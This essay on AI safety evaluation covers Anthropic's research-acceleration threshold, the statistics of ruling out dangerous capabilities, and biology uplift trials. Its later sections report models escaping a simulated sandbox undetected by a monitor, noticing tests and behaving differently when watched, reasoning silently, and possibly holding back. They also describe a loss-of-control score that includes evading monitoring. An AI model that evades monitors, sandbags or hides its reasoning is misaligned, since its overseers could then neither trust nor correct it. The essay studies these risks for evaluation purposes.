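Meeting the threshold doesn't by itself commit Anthropic to a pause. The company plans ambitious security projects, thorough logging of its AI development, more rigorous tests of its models' behaviour, and reports that outsiders review. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

### From February to November

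In February, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. In a risk report that month, Anthropic argued that the chance of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low. In May, METR found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. A survey of Anthropic's staff had too few respondents and poorly framed questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

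Anthropic's next report, *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and covered models up to 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. It was less sure in the private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate there was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This is hard to dispute, since a reader of the public version couldn't have known whether the figure was 1.2 or 1.97.

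Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions of the share-sale documents, which changed quickly over the autumn. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the second version, on 2 November, it admitted that this had already occurred and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR published two documents on 5 November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which METR treats as an early warning. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assessed the more recent pace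 of AI R&D. A day later, Cotra concluded from this assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted report.

The filing came on 10 November. According to Zinner, Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain."

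Most of these statements are compatible. METR's review covered July and Cotra's essay covered October, while Anthropic's decision depends partly on models that don't exist yet. "Plausible" is also a much weaker claim than "already crossed". The real disagreements are over how much the pace has changed and why.

### Whether the pace changed

To look for a trend break, an analyst plots the best models' scores against their dates and compares a straight line with one that bends. The bent line is

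score = a + bt + c × max(0, t − T)

Here t is time and T is the date of the break. The scores rise by b per year before the break and by b + c per year after it, so progress has sped up by a factor of (b + c)/b. The analyst tries many dates for T and keeps the one that fits best. Allowing the line to bend never makes the fit worse, so the analyst must either penalise the extra flexibility or compare the bent and straight lines on data not used to fit them.

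A jump from a single model can easily look like a lasting change in the growth rate. In this invented example, an index has been rising by 10 points a year and stands at 140. In the middle column, growth speeds up to 19 points a year. In the right-hand column, growth stays at 10 points a year, but one model adds a one-time jump of 9 points after six months.

| Months since the supposed break | Faster growth | One leap |
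|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 140 |
| 3 | 144.8 | 142.5 |
| 6 | 149.5 | 154 |
| 9 | 154.3 | 156.5 |
| 12 | 159 | 159 |
| 18 | 168.5 | 164 |

After a year the scores are equal. An analyst who fitted a straight line to the first year of the right-hand column would find a rise of 20.8 points a year and report that progress had more than doubled. Later models' scores fall below that line, which shows that the early rise included a one-time leap.

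Something like this happened with Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking skills were about seven months ahead of the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who saw only the released models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. METR had also seen scores for newer, unreleased Anthropic models, and it dated each of those models from the day most employees could use it. With them included, a lasting change looked more plausible than a single jump.

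Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had tested for acceleration across the industry in April. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data, from a straight line to curves that shoot up to infinity, and scored each on how well it predicted the next six months. It then added one more observation and repeated the test. On three of four measures (a general capability index, the length of tasks that AI can complete, and an index of mathematics tests), accelerating curves predicted better than the straight line. The best fit overall used two lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate remained uncertain.

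The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It is a set of unusual programming tasks in which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for such conditions but have worked hard on mathematics and ordinary programming, where a computer can check the answers. The WeirdML data also included only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes any change in the trend hard to detect.

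So the pace very probably did change, at least on tasks with checkable answers. But Epoch AI's break came with the first reasoning models in 2024, while METR's came at Anthropic in October 2025. Epoch AI's break therefore can't confirm METR's, and it suggests a rival explanation for it.

### By how much

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They took no payment, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times the old pace would not surprise them.

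Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) give the same figures for the range across analyses and for all developers.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
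| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's other analyses of the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same index with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| Estimate before Anthropic's newest internal models | about 1.7 |

The 95 percent interval contains 2, so these scores can't show whether the pace had doubled. The interval is also too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions behind the index. Changing one of those assumptions, how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed, moves the estimate from 1.1 to 2.9.

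That assumption matters because capability has no natural unit. In a standard formula, which Epoch AI uses for its mathematics index, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b the question's difficulty, a how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ an S-shaped function that equals one half at zero. A model that gets half the questions right on a test of uniform difficulty therefore has an ability equal to that difficulty. Suppose last year's model got half of an old test right, and this year's gets half of a new, harder test right. The progress between them is then simply the gap in difficulty between the tests. If few models have middling scores on both, the data hardly constrain that gap. An analyst who puts it at 10 points will find a third less progress than one who puts it at 15. METR said that most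 of its alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. The factor is therefore poorly identifiable, in the sense used earlier for thresholds.

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' are. Only the first would cast doubt on the 1.9 figure. Brinsa adds that Anthropic had gone through a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later rise look bigger than it is.

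The slow stretch matters even more under the policy, which requires double the *fastest* sustained rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's index rose by 12 points in the year to March 2025 and by only 4 in the next seven months. The average is about 10 points a year, so a later pace of 19 points a year is 1.9 times the average but only 1.6 times the pace of the first year. If that first year covered three generations of models, its pace is the baseline under the policy.

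A stricter reading of the policy also lowers the factor. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, AI supplies 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and the other 0.18 comes from elsewhere, perhaps from hiring. Without AI, Anthropic would then be moving at 1.18 times its old pace. The policy requires double the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and 1.9 is only about 1.6 times 1.18. With the same 80 percent share, the total pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one before AI had doubled it. Cotra instead compares the pace with the historical record. The policy's second condition, that AI caused a substantial part of the doubling, gives that reading some support, since it would add little if the first condition already required AI to have caused all of it. On METR's central estimates, whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold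 in October depends on which reading is used.

All these figures concern tasks that people can specify clearly and grade. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That claim covers more than METR measured. How far the gains carry over to open-ended work is still unknown.

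### Why it changed

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the acceleration. It thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that most of the acceleration came from AI by October 2026. The 80 percent is a subjective estimate. Anthropic's staff had no consensus, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

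In an essay, Cotra tests the size of the claimed effect by calculating how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each grow threefold a year. If computing power keeps growing threefold and the total gain must be 81-fold, efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which is three years of threefold gains in one year. Cotra estimates that researchers would have to find efficiency improvements 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

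Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Tripling the rate without more computing power then takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. Since faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra settles on roughly tenfold. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold on average.

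The match is less impressive than it looks, because the staff voted with emoji, METR treats the result as very loose evidence, and the tenfold figure depends heavily on the assumed formula. If labour counted for two thirds of the result instead of half, tripling the rate would take about five times the labour instead of nine. Anthropic also reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), also at METR, inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though some of his colleagues disagree. A bit more than double would fall well short of what Cotra's argument requires. By that argument, anyone who doubts that Anthropic's researchers get four to ten times as much done should also doubt that AI has doubled the pace of progress.

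The main rival explanation is that Anthropic adopted reasoning training later than OpenAI. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and Anthropic followed in February 2025. OpenAI also seems to have gained more at first. In the figures Kaplan published, o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, scored only 7 above its predecessor. If Anthropic scaled up this training in earnest only in late 2025, its scores would rise slowly and then quickly. The acceleration would be smaller with all developers pooled, because OpenAI's gains would already be part of the earlier trend. METR's findings match both predictions.

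This reading also weakens METR's best public argument. The newer internal models make a single jump unlikely, but Epoch AI found that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models, in addition to an initial jump. Late reasoning training would therefore also produce a lasting rise in pace. The timing fits this reading less well, since Anthropic's first reasoning model came eight months before the break. Late reasoning training also can't easily explain the break in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures an earlier stage of training, though that break may have had a separate cause.

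*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the length of tasks that AI can complete, suggests how to tell the explanations apart. It found that this length was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models, took up a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. Anthropic's faster pace should fall back around then if it comes from reasoning training, but hold or rise if it comes from AI-assisted research. A test like WeirdML would also help, since better research methods ought to raise scores even on tasks that developers don't train for.

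*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, raised two further possible explanations for the acceleration. Anthropic might have trained that model with more computing power than the trend would suggest, in which case the pace would later fall back, or it might have tuned its models to its internal tests. METR's finding on computing power is evidence against the first explanation accounting for the whole acceleration. It is harder for outsiders to check whether Anthropic tuned its models to the tests.

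The two sides differ little about late 2025, because METR itself gives other causes a large role. They disagree about 2026. METR's judgement about that period deserves some weight, because its staff saw internal records and talked to the researchers. But Cotra notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration are redacted, and nothing in the public evidence clearly favours AI over late reasoning training as the cause.

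### What outsiders can't check

METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers speed up. METR could disclose where evidence had been redacted and whether a conclusion depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

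The reason for the redactions is fair, since a report on the dangers of rapid progress shouldn't teach rivals how to go faster. But they leave the public with conclusions and without much of the evidence behind them. Outsiders have debated the index, but they can't evaluate the 80 percent figure, or METR's view that no obvious bottleneck will stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, because Anthropic withheld the analysis of bottlenecks too. Publishing everything might not end the dispute. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very unsure how to put it together.

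Secrecy makes the 10 November decision the hardest to assess, because that decision rests on expectations about future models. The material METR could not publish included forecasts of how future models will score. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

There is a good case for letting a company act on expectations, because test scores lag behind the research that produced them. By the time scores prove a doubling, research may have been moving at the faster pace for months. But if an expectation has no date or number attached, no later result can show that it was wrong.

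### A sharper definition

At present, a company that wanted to be below the threshold could choose an analysis that gives 1.1, and one that wanted to be above it could choose 2.9. The remedy is to fix the analysis before the results come in, as earthquake forecasters do. Here is one version, again with invented numbers:

> Before January, Anthropic publishes the tests in its index, the settings for combining them, and the fastest yearly gain it made before AI contributed much, which was 12 points. Anthropic will have crossed the threshold if its best model, released or not, gains at least 24 points in any twelve months. An outside evaluator calculates the gain under five sets of assumptions, also published beforehand, and it must reach 24 points under at least four of them.

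A rule like this would have to allow for new tests, because models become too capable for the old ones to measure their progress. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities most important to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Anthropic could add tests each year, provided that it also ran them on several older models to keep results comparable over time.

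The rule deliberately leaves out the cause, which needs separate evidence. Anthropic could randomly assign some research projects to teams that may use only a year-old model, and compare their progress with that of teams using the newest one. This would be expensive and would miss any help AI gives the company as a whole, such as better shared software, but a few dozen projects would still provide better evidence than an emoji poll.

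To support claims about what it expects, Anthropic would have to register a forecast with an evaluator. For example, it might forecast a 70 percent chance that its index will gain 24 points by November 2027. The evaluator would publish the forecast once the details were no longer useful to rivals. Anthropic could act on the forecast immediately, and everyone else could learn within a year or two how much to trust its next one.

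## Showing that a dangerous capability is absent

The argument at Anthropic was over whether the company had crossed a threshold. Developers releasing a new model more often want to show that it is still below one, because they can then release it with lighter safeguards.

Showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability is harder than showing that it has one, because one success proves the capability, but a model can fail for reasons other than inability. The testers may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. The model may also have refused the task, or performed below its ability because it detected signs of a test.

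### What a clean record shows

Suppose testers put 300 questions to a model and get no dangerous answers. If the true rate of dangerous answers is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^300. At a rate of 1 percent, that chance is only about 5 percent, so the testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent. More generally, after n clean trials,

upper bound on the rate ≈ 3/n

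If a behavior never appears in a set of trials, statisticians use the rule of three to bound its rate. With 95 percent confidence, the rate is at most about 3 divided by the number of trials. Thirty trials without the behavior therefore can't rule out rates below about 10 percent, and lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million trials. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

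An upper bound of 1 percent on the success rate provides little reassurance if a single success is enough to cause the harm. If the true rate is 1 percent, someone who can try 200 times has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble actual use. Three hundred rewordings of one question may provide little more evidence than one trial. If one user in a thousand knows a trick that works half the time, a million users will include a thousand who can exploit it, but testers who don't know the trick may never find it, however many questions they ask.

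The rule also puts an upper bound only on how often a model does something under the tested conditions. A model that always refuses will never show the capability, however many trials are run, but a different prompt or a little further training might reveal that it already had the ability.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

Widely used models answer billions of queries a day, far more than anyone can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, describes a way to learn more from a small test that produced no dangerous answers. The method estimates the probability that each query would produce a dangerous answer, rather than recording only whether it did. Models choose their words partly at random, so a query that a model almost always refuses may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a dangerous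 answer. Much of the risk comes from a few queries with a far higher chance than the rest.

Extreme-value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a shorter record, describes how the largest value in a sample grows with the size of the sample. Let p(n) be the success probability that only one query in n reaches. For large n, Jones and colleagues expected that

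log(−log p(n)) = c − k log n

where c and k are constants. They fitted this line to the ten most effective queries in a test and extended it to larger numbers. Here is an invented example:

| Number of queries | Success probability of the best one | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | forecast |

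The measured probabilities are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent by a quarter, so the next probability is 10^(−2.25), or 0.6 percent. Testers who had sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with the result for the most effective query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time, and were too low 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the test queries, gave forecasts that were too low 72 percent of the time.

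These results are encouraging, but most of them concern the probability of one particular sentence, which researchers can calculate directly from the model. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers counted any answer that contained the key information, so they had to sample at least 100 answers per query. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the best query would work more than half the time.

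The method also did fairly well at forecasting whether a model answering multiple-choice questions would choose options such as resisting a shutdown, with an average error of 5 percentage points. The questions that matter for a safety claim are those where no instructions in the test had made the model prefer the bad option. On these, the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

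A developer who relied on these forecasts would need to allow for the third that are too low. The forecasts also cover at most a thousand times as many queries as the test, and they share the main assumption of the rule of three, that real queries resemble the tested ones. This assumption fails when attackers adapt to the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the computation needed for the first step, estimating each query's risk, then uses extreme-value theory to calculate the chance that at least one of n new queries will exceed a chosen risk. It still relies on the same assumption, because it draws the tested and the new queries from the same source.

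### From a test score to a safety claim

No developer can ask novices to build a real weapon and see whether the model helps. Developers have to argue from something they can test, in several steps:

| Step | What the developer has to show | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task | The real harm requires the tested skill | Attackers find a route that avoids it |
| Elicitation | The score is close to the model's best | Refusals, weak prompts or missing tools lower it |
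| Comparison with experts | The model falls short of people who have the skill | The experts were few, or in a hurry |
| Safety margin | The shortfall is larger than anything the tests missed | New tools or a sudden advance close the gap |

The conclusion that the model is below the threshold depends on all four holding. If each has an independent 90 percent chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is only about 66 percent.

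A proxy that is good for ruling out a capability can be poor at showing that it exists. A written exam on laboratory methods is easier than laboratory work, so a model that fails the exam probably can't guide a novice through the work, but a model that passes might not be able to either. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a sequence that uses this difference. Developers first check whether a new model is weaker than one they have already judged safe. If it isn't, they test whether it lacks some skill that experts consider a bottleneck, such as guiding laboratory work. If they find no remaining bottleneck, they simulate a large part of the threat, with and without the model. Each stage takes more resources than the one before but requires fewer assumptions.

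Refusals during elicitation can hide a dangerous capability. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute told models to break out of a simulated, weakly protected computer environment without alerting a monitor. Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, while earlier models had stayed below 15 percent. But it refused to take part in 64 percent of all its test runs. If it refused equally often in this environment, a tester who counted refusals as failures would have recorded a success rate of about 16 percent and seen little change from earlier models.

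The comparison also depends on what people could do without the model. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) shows that developers had chosen different baselines by May 2025. Anthropic compared its models with the online resources available in 2023, OpenAI with the tools available in 2021, and Amazon with whatever was publicly available at the time of the test. Suppose novices succeed at some task 5 percent of the time with the resources of 2023, 15 percent with today's other models, and 17 percent with a new one. The new model adds 12 percentage points over the 2023 resources but only 2 over today's other models. If the baseline is updated for each release, every model in a long series could look harmless while the danger grew. A fixed baseline avoids this but is less useful for estimating what withholding one more model would achieve.

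### Setting an alarm below the line

Because tests miss things and models keep improving, a developer that waits for a model to reach the threshold may act too late. An alert threshold is a lower level that triggers a fuller assessment or early safeguards. Its distance from the real threshold should cover three things:

alert level = threshold − (elicitation gain + progress before the developer can act + measurement error)

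Suppose the dangerous level on a test is 80 points. The developer retests some old models with today's prompts and tools and finds that they score 10 points more than they did at release. The best scores rise by 2 points a month. The developer tests every four months and needs another two to finish a full assessment and put safeguards in place, so scores could rise by 12 points before the safeguards are ready. With 100 questions, luck can easily lower a score by 8 points. Subtracting all three amounts, 30 points in total, from 80 puts the alert at 50. Testing every two months would allow the developer to raise it to 54.

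These numbers are invented, but a developer can measure the real value of each. The elicitation gain is the easiest to underestimate, because users keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. If the developer publishes the weights, users can keep doing this indefinitely, and nobody can add safeguards later.

A low alert level will produce many false alarms, since few of the models that exceed it will be close to having the dangerous capability. That is tolerable if an alarm leads only to a more careful test. But if every new model exceeds the alert level and the careful test is too slow or too weak to settle the matter, the developer has to choose between acting as if the model had crossed the threshold and releasing it without knowing whether it has.

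### Biology in 2025

Anthropic faced this choice in May 2025 with its new model, Claude Opus 4. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's threshold at the time was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, assuming they had funding and up to a year. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out, so it released the model with stronger safeguards.

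The decision to apply the safeguards seems reasonable, since wrongly leaving them out could have done far more harm than applying them did. The capability was hard to rule out partly because no developer had quantified "significantly". The Forum noted that it was still too early in the field's development to know which combination of evidence would establish whether a model had reached the threshold.

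Hong, Kleinman and colleagues came closer to testing the threshold directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to work through five tasks that model how someone would build a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, including Opus 4, with no safety classifiers to block answers. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

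The main outcome was whether people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

This result says less than a headline of "no effect" would suggest. The 95 percent interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut success by three quarters or multiplied it by two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. The tasks proved much harder than that, and with so few successes the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect:

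| True success rate with AI, if 6.6% succeed without it | Chance that the trial would detect the difference |
|---|---|
| 12% (twice the odds) | 36% |
| 17% (three times the odds) | 73% |

A trial of this size would miss a doubling of the odds almost two times in three. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, the trial would need more than 300 people in each group.

The partial results suggest that AI helped somewhat. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. In growing cells, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

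Participants may also have got less from the models than a determined attacker would. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never showed the model a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, so heavier use might not have helped much.

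The trial is better evidence about how often novices succeed with AI than about how much AI helps them. Of the 77 people with AI, 73 failed, so a true success rate above about 13 percent is unlikely for similar novices. The participants did the tasks as separate exercises and didn't have to find materials or set up a laboratory, so a real attacker would face further obstacles. But these results apply only to the models of mid-2025. Developers had released stronger ones by the time the results came out in February 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case for leading models.

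### The higher threshold in 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the company's lower biological threshold, which covers weapons that already exist. The main question had become whether a model had crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it.

A trial like the one with novices would be hard to repeat with experts. Only a few hundred people have the relevant expertise, so it would be difficult to recruit enough of them, and designing a new weapon as an exercise would itself be dangerous. Anthropic therefore has to rely more on proxies and expert judgement, where mistakes are harder to spot.

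The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the verdict but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. This is mainly a criticism of the safety margin, because a margin based on average progress can't cover a model that improves much faster than average. This recently happened in another field, when Mythos Preview's hacking skills were about seven months ahead of the trend. In the example with the alert at 50 points, a leap of that size would add 14 points at once, more than the 12 that the developer had allowed for half a year of progress. Anthropic could widen the margin, but then more models would fall inside it, and the company could claim less often that a model was safely below the threshold.

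### Tests that top models have nearly exhausted

To show that a model is below some level of ability, testers need tasks at that level that the model fails. They are running out of such tasks. METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Most tasks in METR's original collection took people eight hours or less.

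METR first tried adding longer tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, used the expanded collection to re-estimate the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models METR had measured before. Most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error, which suggests the two collections measure much the same thing. But leading models had already nearly exhausted the new collection too, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

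When a model can solve most of a test's hardest tasks, the test still gives a lower bound on what the model can do, but showing that it is safely below a threshold requires an upper bound. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because only 19 tasks were longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. These data are enough to show that the model could handle five-hour tasks, but not that it was safely below 40 hours, a full working week.

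Still longer tasks are hard to time, because few people will spend weeks on a task just so that METR can time them. For many long tasks, METR estimates the human time instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent however the analysis treated the uncertainty in human times. But if the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from each other, every time horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A model measured at 12 hours could then have a true horizon anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. The trend may therefore be reliable even though no one can say whether a model is above or below a given level.

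Equal proportional increases in task length may not be equally hard for AI to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer who sets an alert at a tenth of the dangerous task length might get much more or much less warning than expected, depending on where the threshold lies.

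For its November 2026 update, METR added both longer tasks and ones that require more judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Epoch AI tried tasks from its own daily work. None of the six models it tested met the standard it expects of employees, as Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

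Failure on tests like these is informative again, because they are hard enough that even the best models have room to improve. That may not last. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Such tests also depend on human graders, which makes them slow to run and makes trends hard to establish. They support only narrow conclusions, since a model with poor research judgement might still be an excellent hacker.

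### Models that suspect a test

Evaluators learn something from a model's failure on a hard test only if the model was trying, and from its good behaviour only if it would behave the same way when nobody was checking. Both conditions become doubtful once models can recognise tests.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases in AISI's pre-release tests, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). The model may not have acted on that possibility, and a model that behaves well for good reasons may also notice that a scenario looks artificial. But 凤凰网 reports that AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them.

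Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 300 trials. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour is about 1 percent. If the testers trust only the 4 percent of trials in which the model showed no suspicion of being tested, they have 12 trials left, and the bound rises to about 22 percent. That is the most pessimistic reading, but to reject it, the testers would need evidence that suspicion makes no difference to the model's behaviour.

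OpenAI says that its newer models, too, can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). An obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. Inconsistent data or odd responses from a simulated tool can reveal a test, so testers have to get such details right, and better models will presumably detect smaller errors. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, and has AI agents search for misbehaviour. Records of real use involve no artificial scenarios, but they contain few of the rare, high-stakes situations that testers care about most.

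Testers can also read a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, which is how they can count such cases. This works only if the model writes its suspicions down. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any reasoning. For earlier models, the limit had been about 6 minutes. A model that can do that could also work out silently that it is in a test. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that some properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening faster than they expected.

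Developers can partly address the risk that a model is holding back in capability tests by training a copy on the dangerous task and rewarding it for success, which makes holding back harder to sustain. If the copy still fails after serious training, the capability is probably missing. The same approach can't show how a model would behave outside a test, because rewarding good behaviour in tests may teach the model to behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested.

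## Scores meant to foresee loss of control

A model's ability to recognise tests weakens every safety claim, especially claims about loss of control, because these concern what a model would do if people couldn't stop it. Severe loss of control has never happened. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that people could fully observe it only once the system had become difficult or impossible to contain. Researchers therefore check their indicators against stand-ins, such as staged failures in simulations, tests of single steps like self-copying, and real incidents that people managed to end.

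### Motive, capability and evasion in one number

Huang and colleagues borrow from criminology the idea that harmful conduct requires a motive, the ability to act on it and weak control. They score AI models on a version of each:

| Factor | Aspects |
|---|---|
| Misaligned motive (M) | Curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over humans, sycophancy |
| Harm-enabling capability (C) | Autonomy, hacking, knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction |
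| Monitoring evasion (E) | Awareness of its situation, hiding ability, deception, persuasion, sabotage of monitoring |

They measure these 13 aspects with 29 tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. They average the tasks within each aspect and the aspects within each factor, then multiply:

loss-of-control score = M × C × E

Huang and colleagues multiply the three factor scores, so a model with scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4 would get 0.096. They multiply because they think loss of control requires all three factors together. For example, a capable model with bad motives stays controllable if it can't evade monitoring.

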